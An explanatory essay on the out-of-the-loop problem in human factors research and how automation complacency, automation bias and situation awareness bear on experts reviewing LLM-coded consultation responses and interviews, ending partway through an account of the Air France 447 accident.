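# The out-of-the-loop problem and expert review of AI-coded qualitative data

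## Supervising automation and coding text: the background

The out-of-the-loop performance problem is that people who have been supervising automation become less able to notice its failures and take over the task. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, know it mainly from cockpits and industrial control rooms. Text analysis now involves the same division of labour, as research teams and government departments use large language models to sort interviews and public comments into themes, then ask an expert to check the results. This raises the question of whether someone who only checks an AI's analysis can still judge it.

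The loop is the cycle of acting on a machine, seeing what happens and acting again. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024), by a NASA researcher who studies pilots and air traffic controllers, explains it with everyday machines. A driver shifting gears in a manual car in rush-hour traffic is in the loop. Someone who fills a coffee maker, sets the timer and goes to bed is out of the loop, with no control over the brewing and no feedback until they smell the coffee. Both positions are easier than being on the loop, where a person's only job is to make sure the automation does what its designers intended and to step in if it doesn't. To supervise the coffee maker all night, a person would need it to show what state it was in, and would have to know the order of its states well enough to predict the next one and notice if it didn't occur.

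Engineers use the term "supervisory control" for work in which a person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and intervenes when needed, rather than doing the task by hand. An expert who approves or corrects a model's analysis of a thousand public comments is doing supervisory control.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic statement of the difficulty is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist then at University College London. She reasoned from earlier studies of industrial process control, with some examples from the flight deck, and ran no experiment of her own.

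She argues that a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable will try to remove them by automating everything he can. The operator is left with whatever tasks he cannot automate, an arbitrary collection that was not chosen to suit people's strengths. The operator usually still has to monitor whether the automatic system is running correctly and, when it is not, take over or call someone more experienced.

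Taking over requires skill, and automation has removed the chances to practise it. Bainbridge's example is a step change, in which an operator moves a process from one level of output to another. An experienced operator does this smoothly with few actions, while a novice makes the output swing above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may perform like a novice when he takes over. If so, he will struggle to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsy corrections. He also takes over when something has probably gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling, which calls for a better operator than average.

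Knowledge decays in much the same way, and this part of the argument matters more for people who work with text. People easily recall what they use often. They also acquire working knowledge of a process only by trying things and seeing whether they succeed, which is why they retain so little from classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge pointed out that the first people to monitor an automated plant had once run it by hand, and that the plant depended on this experience, which their successors would not have.

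Operators also need to know the current state of the process. In manually controlled plants, they would come into the control room a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over from an automatic system has not had that time and decides on very little information. Later researchers used the term "situation awareness" for perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next.

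An operator who is asked only to watch eventually stops paying attention. Citing Norman Mackworth's vigilance research, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can maintain effective visual attention for only about half an hour when watching a source on which very little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and an operator who has seen the system work properly for a long time will not be looking. Making operators keep a log is a traditional but weak remedy, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

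Monitoring has a more basic problem than tiredness, one that led Bainbridge to write that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." A plant installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The computer works faster and takes more factors into account, so he cannot verify its decisions as they happen and can only judge more generally whether they seem acceptable. And if the plant bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to see why the operator's judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

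She recommended a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, where managers would not take that idea seriously, practice on a simulator. She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual control, may need the largest investment in training, because their operators learn almost nothing on the job. She was wary of keeping operators busy with checking instead. In one study she mentions, a computer aid made overall performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer's answers as well.

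Bainbridge also speculated that operators might learn little about a process from a display so well designed that they could take it in without thinking. She drew on memory research suggesting that people remember material better the more they have had to process its meaning. The same concern applies to a tidy list of themes drawn from thousands of comments that the reader has never opened.

She also observed that people can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure but do much worse under it. A chemical process keeps moving while the operator thinks, whereas a reviewer can reread a written comment and return to it later. Her points about timing and sudden takeover therefore matter little for reviewing text. The points worth testing are those that do not depend on speed, which concern unused knowledge, long monitoring and the authority of the checker.

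### Attention, complacency and bias

In the 1940s, Mackworth ran experiments to find the best shift length for airborne radar operators. Shalev describes Mackworth's task, now known as the clock test, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*. Participants watched a six-inch pointer travel round a plain white surface. It moved the same distance every second, but occasionally skipped a step, which they had to report. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or once every hundred movements. Some participants did this for an hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a 30-minute break between them.

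Detection dropped sharply after the first half hour and stayed low for the rest of the session. This decline in detecting rare signals as time on watch increases is called the vigilance decrement. The break eliminated it. Mackworth also tried other ways to keep people alert. In one version, they had to listen for a telephone while watching the clock. Waiting for the call made them worse overall, but their performance improved sharply when a message after an hour urged them to try harder. In another version, he gave them a second display and told them to expect more signals while an aircraft passed through a danger zone. That had no effect, which suggests that a briefing may not fix inattention.

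Shalev makes the comparison with text directly, noting that a spelling mistake is easy to find in one sentence but a long document is harder to review. The comparison is limited because comments differ from one another, some are interesting, and a model may miscode far more than one in a hundred. The clock test is a good reason to distrust a four-hour reviewing session, but it cannot be used to estimate how many wrong codes a reviewer will miss in the first twenty minutes.

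Even alert people may check an automated system less often than its actual error rate warrants, which is called automation complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found complacency when people had several tasks at once, so that manual work competed with the automated task for their attention. This suggests that a reviewer with no other tasks should be less prone to complacency than one who is also answering email and drafting the policy paper.

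Automation bias means following a system's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. It overlaps with complacency, which is a failure to look, but researchers have often studied the two separately. A reviewer who approves two hundred AI codings without opening the comments underneath is complacent, even if every coding is right. A reviewer who reads each comment carefully but still accepts a wrong code, because the machine suggested it and it sounded reasonable, shows automation bias, which can appear only when the system is wrong. More time might help the first reviewer, but it is much less obvious what would help the second.

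Under *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission), providers of high-risk systems must enable human overseers to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on it. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, find that by focusing on providers, the law does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

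### How people code text

Thematic analysis is a family of methods for finding and interpreting patterns of meaning in text. Researchers use it on interviews, open survey answers, diaries, letters to a ministry and other texts where people use their own words and counting those words would not capture what they meant. The best-known version, by the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, has six phases. The researcher reads the material until it is familiar, attaches codes to passages, groups the codes into candidate themes, reviews the themes against the data, defines and names them, and writes the report. In practice, researchers go back and forth between the phases.

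A code is a label attached to a passage. A codebook is the agreed list of codes with their definitions, so that several people can apply them in the same way. Take an invented comment, sent to a health authority that has moved a clinic across town:

> "It's two buses each way now. Mum says she's fine, she doesn't need to see the doctor that often anyway."

Three codes might apply:

- A: difficult journey
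- B: little need for appointments
- C: going without care

Code A is hardly in dispute, but B and C are competing interpretations of the second sentence. A coder would choose B if they took the mother at her word, and C if they thought she was saying what people say when they have given up on something and do not want a fuss. Her wording alone does not settle which is right. A coder who had read forty other comments from the same estate, several of them about skipped check-ups, might readily choose C, while one who had read only this comment might choose B or neither. If A and C often appear together, the researcher may build a theme from them, perhaps that distance is quietly deterring patients, which is a broader claim than any single comment supports.

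Researchers disagree about how far coding choices can be right or wrong. Many teams treat the codebook as a measuring instrument and want coders to agree. Researchers who use reflexive thematic analysis see their own interpretation as the source of the findings, so they don't regard any single coding as the correct one.

### What the model does and where the reviewer comes in

Language models can take over most of these steps, and designers differ over how much reading they leave to people. In *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis*, Ornelas, Araújo and colleagues (2025) set out a sequence in which researchers and model alternate. The researchers first read the excerpts without the model. They then give it a prompt containing the research context, a description of the data, the coding task, criteria for a good code and the output format. The model returns a table with a quotation, its codes and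 a justification in each row. In their own study of how software engineers learn from colleagues, which used GPT-4, one interviewee said of a manager, "She had false empathy, it wasn't genuine." GPT-4 proposed one code for recognising false empathy and another for observing inauthentic managerial behaviour. Its justification was that the engineer had learned by perceiving a lack of authenticity in a leader.

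The coding is respectable, but the two codes are nearly duplicates, and a person has to decide whether to keep both. Ornelas and colleagues have the researchers check every code against its quotation, merge duplicates, reword vague labels and discard codes that oversimplify what someone said. The model then groups the remaining codes into themes, the researchers revise the themes, the model looks for codes to merge within each theme, and the researchers make the final check. They had read the excerpts before the model produced anything so that they could recognise when its suggestions departed from what people meant.

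The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes Consult, a tool that the UK government's Incubator for AI built to analyse the responses. Normally, analysts read a sample of the responses, draw up a list of themes, train a team to use the list, and then have the team read everything. Consult splits the work into two stages that many similar systems also use.

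In theme generation, software searches all the responses to a question for common topics and condenses them into a proposed list of themes. Policy experts look at the list alongside some example responses. They can merge, split or add themes and rewrite the descriptions, and the list goes forward once they approve it.

In theme mapping, a language model assigns each response one or more themes from the approved list. A reviewer then sees one response at a time, next to a column of tickboxes with the model's choices already ticked. She changes the ticks if she disagrees, saves, and moves on to the next response. Themes here are labels for sorting responses, as codes are in academic work.

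An error has different consequences at each stage. If the list lacks a theme for going without care, even a careful reviewer cannot assign that theme to the mother's comment, although Consult does provide an "Other" box for reasons that the list does not cover. If the list is good and the model has left a box unticked, a reviewer can quickly tick it, provided that she reads the comment and thinks of the missing theme. Missing ticks are harder to notice than wrong ones, because an unticked box looks the same whether the model missed the theme or the theme does not apply.

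The tickbox reviewer is also further from the material than a traditional coder. She reads the responses the tool shows her, already labelled, and may never have built a codebook from raw comments. This is Bainbridge's problem of generations in an office setting. The first reviewers of AI coding have usually coded by hand for years, and nobody yet knows how people without that experience will review.

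### Scoring the match between person and model

Most evaluations of AI coding report how closely the model's codes match a person's, and two measures dominate.

The F1 score combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the codes assigned by the AI that the human coder also assigned. Recall is the share of the human coder's codes that the AI found. A timid system that assigns a code only when it is certain will have high precision and low recall, and a system that ticks every box will have the reverse. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

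F1 = 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall)

It ranges from 0 to 1 and, because it is a harmonic mean, is closer to the lower of the two figures than an ordinary average would be.

In the example of the mother and the two buses, the reviewer assigns A and C, and the AI assigns only A. The AI's single code is correct, so its precision is 1. It found one of the reviewer's two codes, so its recall is 0.5. That gives F1 = 2 / (1 + 2) = 2/3, or about 0.67, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.75. Makinson and colleagues calculate a score like this for each response and then average across responses, so that long answers with many themes do not dominate. They leave out responses with no assigned themes, because F1 is undefined for them.

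F1 does not take into account what the codes mean. If the AI had ticked all three boxes, its recall would have been 1, its precision two-thirds and its F1 score 0.8, which is higher than before, even though codes B and C contradict each other. A missed code also counts the same whether it covered a passing remark or the main point of the comment.

Cohen's kappa answers a different question: how much better do two coders agree than they would by luck? The correction matters because most codes are rare, and two people who hardly ever use a code will agree most of the time simply by leaving it out. The formula is

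kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement between coders, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders each assign code C to 10 of 100 comments, but only 5 of those comments are the same. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither gave the code, so their observed agreement is high, at 0.90. If each had assigned the code to 10 comments at random, they would still have agreed on 82 comments on average (0.1 × 0.1 for both assigning it, plus 0.9 × 0.9 for neither). Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

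Both measures compare the AI's coding with a human's, and it matters how the person produced theirs. In independent coding the person doesn't see the AI's codes, while in review coding the person starts from those codes and corrects them, as Consult's reviewers do. Makinson and colleagues treat the reviewer's version as the correct answer when they calculate F1, but they note that theme mapping is often subjective and that the reviewer isn't guaranteed to be right. With review coding, if the reviewer saves every screen without reading it, the two versions match perfectly and the AI scores 1. A high score can therefore mean either that the model coded well or that the reviewer stopped checking, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

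## Two laboratory experiments on monitoring and control

Bainbridge reasoned from other people's studies of industrial plants. In the 1990s, researchers in the United States tested similar ideas by giving volunteers a simulated system, making its automation fail and recording how they responded. Two of these experiments cover the two halves of the out-of-the-loop problem. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh counted how many failures people noticed while they were busy with other work. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris measured how long people took to make a decision themselves after their expert system broke down.

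### Watching gauges while doing something else

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran two experiments in which a total of 40 people performed a simple flight simulation on a personal computer, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had already described the main set-up in detail in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, with results from 24 adults aged 19 to 43.

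Participants had three tasks in separate windows of one screen. They always did two of them by hand, using a joystick to hold a drifting target in the centre of its window and switching pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at a set level. Software handled the third task, monitoring four meters that showed temperature and pressure. The pointers normally wavered around the middle of the scale, but occasionally one shifted away from it, which counted as a malfunction. When the software detected the malfunction, a red warning light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When the software missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to spot the stray pointer and press a key. If the participant did not, the fault disappeared ten seconds after it began.

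Sixteen malfunctions occurred at unpredictable intervals in each ten-minute block. For one group of participants, the software's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) for half of this group and 9 (56.25%) for the other half. For a second group, reliability switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Everyone completed 12 blocks over four half-hour sessions, and the experimenters turned the software off for the last two blocks.

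People in the constant group therefore had to catch either two failures in every block or seven in every block, while people in the variable group alternated between two and seven. Both groups averaged 4.5 failures per block, so if one group caught a larger share, it was not because it had more failures to practise on.

The researchers expected the two groups to perform equally at first and then diverge. They based this on the psychologist Ellen Langer's account of how people form a fixed attitude to a device when they first encounter it, and how that attitude hardens each time the device behaves the same way. As predicted, the groups did not differ significantly in the first block but did in every later one. After the fourth block, the variable group was catching more than 80% of the failures, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. According to the 1993 paper, the constant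 group became substantially worse at about 20 minutes under automation. When the software stopped working entirely, the constant group improved but still did not reach the variable group's level.

The researchers were surprised that people in the constant group were not significantly better at monitoring the software when it caught only 9 of the 16 malfunctions in ten minutes than when it caught 14. Seven misses should have given them plenty of reason to watch it. The result suggests that people stopped looking because the software's performance was steady, even when it was poor. The subgroups were small, though, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between them.

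The instructions may also have lowered detection in both groups. The experimenters told participants that the monitoring task would be automated and that they should focus on the other two tasks. They added that the software was not completely reliable, and that participants had to supervise it and catch whatever it missed. A manager who tells a policy team that the AI does the coding and they only need to monitor it is giving much the same instruction. Everyone heard the same wording, so it can't explain the difference between the groups.

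The effect disappeared in the 1993 study when system monitoring was the participants' only task. They detected failures very efficiently whether reliability was constant or variable, so they could evidently see a stray pointer and knew how to respond. Mackworth's radar watchers got worse even with a single task, so competition from the other two tasks explains the constant group's missed failures better than a vigilance decrement does.

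A reviewer who does nothing but check codes may not do as well. Anyone who looks at a gauge can see that its pointer is off centre, but a reviewer can't recognise a wrong code until she has read the comment and thought about what its writer meant. Having no other work gives her more time to check, but each check still takes far more effort than glancing at a gauge.

### Where attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey explain these results by how people divide limited attention. Participants see the effects of neglecting the joystick or the fuel pumps at once, because the target drifts and the tanks run low. The automated meters give no such feedback, so participants shift their attention to the manual tasks and nothing prompts them to shift it back. In the simulator, a missed fault corrected itself after ten seconds and left no trace, so a participant who had stopped looking had every reason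 to think the software was working well. Similarly, when a reviewer accepts a wrong code, it goes into a table of counts and the reviewer gets no later sign of the error.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* traces complacency and automation bias partly to similar attentional processes, and argues that both also depend on the person, the situation and the system.

They report complacency in both experts and novices, and conclude that simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias also affects experts, novices and teams, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. Experience in qualitative research or a warning to reviewers would therefore not be enough protection. This is an extrapolation, because the review appeared more than a decade before anyone used large language models to code interviews, but nothing in the attentional account suggests that text should be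 an exception.

Varying the software's reliability kept people checking in the 1993 study, but deliberately making a coding tool worse at intervals would be impractical. Handing the task back to the operator from time to time, much as Bainbridge recommended, is more practical. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* mentions this as a known remedy and says that the conditions that produce and prevent complacency are well understood from experiments. It adds that the experiments lacked a strong psychological theory, and offers a computational model to fill that gap.

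### A decision after the expert system fails

A person who notices a failure then has to do the work. In another experiment from their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues found less trouble with this than Bainbridge might have expected, with no sustained loss of performance when people returned to manual control. Twenty-four young adults worked on the same three tasks. Eighteen of them did everything by hand for ten minutes, left one task to the software for ten minutes, and then took it back, repeating the cycle four times. The other six, a comparison group, did not use the automation.

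The participants had not followed the software closely while it ran their tasks. The experimenters had built small lapses into the software's performance, such as a slow drift of the tracking target. Participants reported half of the lapses in tracking, 40% of those in monitoring and a quarter of those in fuel management. They could take a task back competently even after missing much of what the software had done. But they had been away for only ten minutes, and someone returning to a joystick can see at once where the target is.

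Endsley and Kiris used a task that depended more on judgement. Their participants made navigation decisions with varying amounts of help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a course of action. Some participants had no help, and some received recommendations but made the decision themselves. Others had to approve the system's choice before it took effect, or could only veto it. With full automation, the system decided and acted alone. Then the expert system failed, and everyone had to decide unaided.

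People who had been relying on the system took longer to decide, and this delay was associated with a poorer understanding of the situation. Both problems were worst after full automation and less severe among people who had kept some role in the decisions. The researchers concluded that the level of control was a major factor in how much awareness people lost.

In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a 2000 talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society, Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: perception (level 1), comprehension (level 2) and projection into the near future (level 3).

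Endsley's main example in the talk is the crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The crew wanted to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo, which was marked R on their map, so they entered R into the flight management computer. In the computer's database, R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, so the aircraft turned left, away from Cali. The pilots took more than a minute to notice that they were off course and spent several more working out why. They turned back towards the right course but kept descending. By Endsley's account, they knew their altitude (level 1), but nothing indicates that they realised how close they were to the mountains.

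The levels apply fairly well to coding text, with some adjustment. A reviewer has level 1 awareness if she knows what the comments mention, such as buses, appointments and a mother who says she is fine. At level 2, she understands that people on this estate are going without care. Level 3 is harder to apply because comments don't change over time, but a reviewer who can predict which kind of comment the model will get wrong next has something like it.

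Researchers measure awareness in a simulator by interrupting people to ask them questions, as in Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Kaber's report to NASA, *Situation Awareness & Levels of Automation*, describes a version for airline pilots. The software freezes the simulated flight, hides the displays and presents questions to the pilot, then compares the answers with the aircraft's recorded state. The score is the percentage of correct answers. This version has about 45 questions, with 20 on perception, 16 on comprehension and 9 on projection.

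Endsley and Kiris asked about both perception and comprehension, and found that automation had lowered comprehension but left perception largely intact. Endsley lists three ways in which automation can reduce awareness: people may stop watching, through complacency or a vigilance decrement; the machine may change or remove the feedback they used to get; or they may shift from active to passive processing, following someone else's reasoning instead of doing their own. The pattern of results led Endsley and Kiris to the third explanation. Either of the first two should have made participants do badly on the simple factual questions. Participants knew the facts but had a weaker grasp of what those facts meant for the decision, as one would expect of people who had not had to use them.

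Endsley and Kiris argue by elimination that the shift to passive processing is the most likely cause. Their caution is suitable because they tested what people had understood but could not observe the processing directly.

Endsley and Kiris's explanation describes a reviewer of AI codes more closely than anything else in this early research. Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, define a passive information processor as someone who observes the actions of another person or a computer and agrees or disagrees with them. Someone in active control also plans, makes decisions, selects responses and carries them out. A civil servant who looks at a row of ticked boxes and saves the screen is agreeing or disagreeing with a computer's actions. If Endsley and Kiris are right, she could read every comment carefully and still end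 the week with a weaker understanding of the consultation than a colleague who had coded it by hand.

### Ten ways to divide a task

If passivity causes the out-of-the-loop problem, designers could leave people part of the work. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested ten ways of dividing a task between a person and a computer. They split the task into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one, and carrying it out. They assigned each function to the person, the computer or both.

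| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting | Carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
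| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Thirty students tried the levels on a task that resembled a video game. Coloured boxes of various sizes moved towards the centre of a display at different speeds, and the students had to eliminate them before they got there. They earned points for each box eliminated and lost points for each one that reached the centre. They could not eliminate every box, so they needed a strategy. Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation failed three times at random moments, each time leaving the student in manual control for a minute. In the other two, the simulation froze three times for SAGAT questions.

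While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy themselves and the computer helped carry it out, as in action support and batch processing. When the automation failed, students who had left the execution to the computer were at a disadvantage. Students recovered most slowly after batch processing and automated decision making, both of which let them line up targets in advance. Kaber and Endsley think these students were concentrating on what came next and paid too little attention to the present.

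Performance was significantly worse when the student and the computer both proposed strategies than when either did so alone. Kaber and Endsley suggest that generating options may have overloaded the students, who had to think of their own strategies and also consider the computer's, much like the operators with the unhelpful computer aid in Bainbridge's example. This result matters for text analysis because theme generation in tools such as Consult is effectively joint generation.

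However, the result depends on the measure. Students working with joint generation addressed fewer boxes, but at some of these levels they also let fewer reach the centre. The fewest boxes reached the centre under the rigid system, where the computer generated the options alone, and under automated decision making, where the computer and the student both generated them. A team drafting a list of themes might accept slower work in exchange for fewer misses, because delay matters much less to it than missing a theme. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against drafting themes with a model, though it is a reason to allow more time than one might expect from the word "assistance".

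The awareness results fit poorly with the theory of passive processing. As in the navigation study, the levels differed only on the comprehension questions, but in the opposite direction. Students understood the state of the task better at the four levels where the computer made or shared in the selection, including supervisory control and full automation, than under manual control or at the other levels with computer help.

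Endsley and Kaber also found that workload was lower when the computer selected the targets, and they attribute the better comprehension to the time this freed. A student who no longer had to choose each target could look at the whole display. The results of both experiments could hold for their own tasks, because making decisions helps people to understand a situation, but making them in a hurry leaves less time to take it in. Hand coding may therefore produce a better understanding than reviewing when there is a fortnight to spare, but may not when there is a ministerial deadline to meet.

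### How much checking is enough

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki criticized how researchers had been diagnosing complacency, arguing that missing a failure does not make someone complacent. A person with several things to watch will miss some signals even if they divide their attention in the best possible way. Their monitoring is complacent only if they check less often than the optimal rate, so researchers have to work out that rate before calling anyone complacent.

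In the gauge experiment, a fault that the software missed lasted ten seconds, so someone who glanced at the meters every 20 seconds would catch about half of these faults. To be sure of catching them all, they would have to look at least every ten seconds, or 60 times in a block. In the high-reliability condition, that means 60 glances to find two faults, while also using a joystick and keeping two fuel tanks level. A detection rate of 50% could therefore come from either carelessness or a sensible plan.

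A simple version of the same reasoning applies to a reviewer. Let p be the chance that the AI has coded a comment wrongly, L the cost of leaving the error in, and c the cost of checking. If a check always finds the error, it is worth making when

p × L > c

Suppose a check takes one minute and an uncorrected error takes up five minutes of someone's time later. If the AI miscodes one comment in ten, a check saves only half a minute on average, so skipping it is reasonable. If the AI miscodes one in three, a check saves about 1.7 minutes on average, and a reviewer who skips it is being complacent. But reviewers learn the error rate by checking, so a reviewer who stops altogether can no longer tell whether skipping checks is reasonable. The harm from an uncorrected error is also hard to measure in minutes when the error could hide a group of patients who are going without care.

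The results in the 1992 report are a good answer to the objection Moray and Inagaki raised eight years later. The variable group caught far more failures than the constant group and did no worse at tracking and fuel management. The constant group could apparently have watched the meters more closely without doing worse on the other tasks, as one would expect if it was checking too little. With only 24 participants, the study might have missed a decline in performance on those tasks, but only a small one.

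*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* examines complacency more formally. It calculates the most efficient way to divide attention in a simulation of this kind and compares earlier participants with it. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. People who used constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, which is consistent with complacency. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. The authors therefore conclude that complacency does not explain the poor monitoring. The participants may instead have been slowly learning to manage a difficult set of tasks without much feedback.

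### Do these concepts explain anything?

A more radical objection is that complacency and situation awareness only rename the events they are meant to explain. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, use complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday notion that scientists have adopted without making it scientific. They argue that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into specific, measurable parts, that nobody can prove them false, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover.

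The charge of relabelling is partly justified. NASA's incident reporting system defined complacency as "self-satisfaction which may result in non-vigilance", which defines one state of mind by two others and gives an investigator nothing to measure. Parasuraman and colleagues conceded in 1992 that the term was still poorly defined. But they predicted which group would miss more failures and that the gap would emerge over time, and either prediction could have proved wrong. They found that people who do several tasks at once miss more automation failures when the automation's reliability is constant. They did not measure self-satisfaction, and the finding does not depend on the word "complacency".

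Dekker and Hollnagel propose that researchers pay less attention to inferred states of mind and more to the characteristics of performance. Researchers studying a reviewer of AI codes would record how often she opens the full comment, how long she spends on it and how many wrong codes she corrects, without trying to establish how complacent she feels.

In a 2008 reply, Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation against the claim that these concepts are unfalsifiable. They cited a large body of experiments on all three. They argued that the concepts are distinct from performance, and that researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings and model them on a computer.

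SAGAT lets a researcher measure a pilot's situation awareness before anything has gone wrong with the flight, because his answer to a question about his altitude can be scored as right or wrong. This weakens a criticism that Dekker later repeated in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, citing a warning by the psychologist John Flach, that explanations based on a loss of awareness are circular. An accident investigator reasons in a circle if he infers from a crash that the crew had lost awareness, then uses that loss to explain the crash. An experimenter avoids this problem by measuring awareness separately. Dekker directed the criticism at Parasuraman and Manzey's model, among others, because it connects complacency, attention and the loss of situation awareness.

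Endsley and Kaber measured awareness separately from performance, and their results are mixed on whether awareness predicts what people do. Automated decision making was among the levels of automation with the best comprehension scores, but also among those from which students recovered most slowly after a failure. This supports Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's argument that awareness and performance are different things, but it weakens the claim that people are slow to take over because they have lost awareness. The comparison is rough, because the students answered the questions in one pair of trials and faced the failures in the other. Still, it is a good reason not to treat a reviewer's knowledge of the data as proof that she will catch the model's mistakes, or her catching them as proof that she knows the data.

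*Broken components versus broken systems*, another reply to Dekker, argues that situation awareness is lost by systems rather than by individual people. In this view, Dekker's criticism assumes an approach that treats the operator as a faulty part, and inevitably leads to doubting the whole concept of situation awareness. For a coding team, the relevant knowledge would be spread over the codebook, the software's display, the reviewer and the colleagues she asks about a difficult comment. The system is as much at fault as the reviewer if the screen shows a comment and its ticks but not the forty similar comments that would make sense of it.

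Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) have since widened their criticism to the whole field. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, they object to treating variation in how people work as a defect that training, procedures, design or automation should remove. They argue that designers can only imagine how people will do a job, that the real work always differs, and that systems function because people adapt to the difference. They cite a study of operating theatres by Richard Cook and David Woods, in which a new system for monitoring heart patients displayed information in a form that staff could not use to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Before every operation, technicians therefore plugged in the cables, labelled the channels and rearranged the windows to rebuild a usable display, which the staff called the "normal" screen.

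Reviewers of coded text make similar adjustments when a comment does not fit the list of codes. They stretch a definition, leave a note for a colleague, or merge two themes. A researcher who scored reviewers against a fixed set of correct codes would count some of these adjustments as mistakes, and might rate a reviewer who accepted every AI suggestion as more accurate.

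## Airline pilots: Air France 447 and the loss of flying skill

Airline pilots use automation for most of a career, while the volunteers in these experiments used it for a few hours at most. Pilots are therefore a better test of Bainbridge's claim that unused skills fade. A fatal accident in 2009 supports the claim, and a simulator study published five years later supports it more directly.

### The last minutes of flight 447

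Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 and crashed into the Atlantic less than four hours later. Search teams took 23 months to recover the flight recorders from the seabed. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French civil aviation accident investigator, uses the recordings to reconstruct the flight almost second by second.

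Shortly after 2:00 UTC, the captain went to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The autopilot was holding the aircraft at 35,000 feet. The copilot flying had about 2,900 hours of experience, 800 of them on this type of aircraft. His colleague, whose job was to monitor, had about 6,500 hours, 4,500 of them on the type.

An airliner measures its airspeed with pitot probes, small tubes that face into the oncoming air. At 2:10:05, the speed readings began to disagree, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes, and the autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected. The flight computers also switched to a backup mode called alternate law, which lacks the normal mode's protection against stalling. A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, becomes too steep. It then loses much of its lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

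The pilot flying said, "I have the controls." The aircraft had begun to roll to the right, and he corrected this with large sideways movements of the stick while pulling the nose up. Within ten seconds he had raised the nose from about 2.5 degrees above the horizon, its angle in cruise, to as much as 11 degrees. The aircraft was soon climbing at up to 7,000 feet a minute, which at that altitude it could do only by losing speed.

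Both copilots noticed a problem with their airspeed readings within about ten seconds. Neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, which gives precautionary pitch and thrust settings. The monitoring pilot read out messages from the central warning display, then realised that the aircraft was climbing and told his colleague several times to go down. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. The monitoring pilot probably took this as a sign that his colleague would correct the flight path, and went back to looking for the fault.

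The stall warning started at 2:10:51 and sounded for 54 seconds. The pilot flying applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. About 15 seconds into the warning, the airspeed readings agreed again, so the original fault had lasted roughly a minute. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall.

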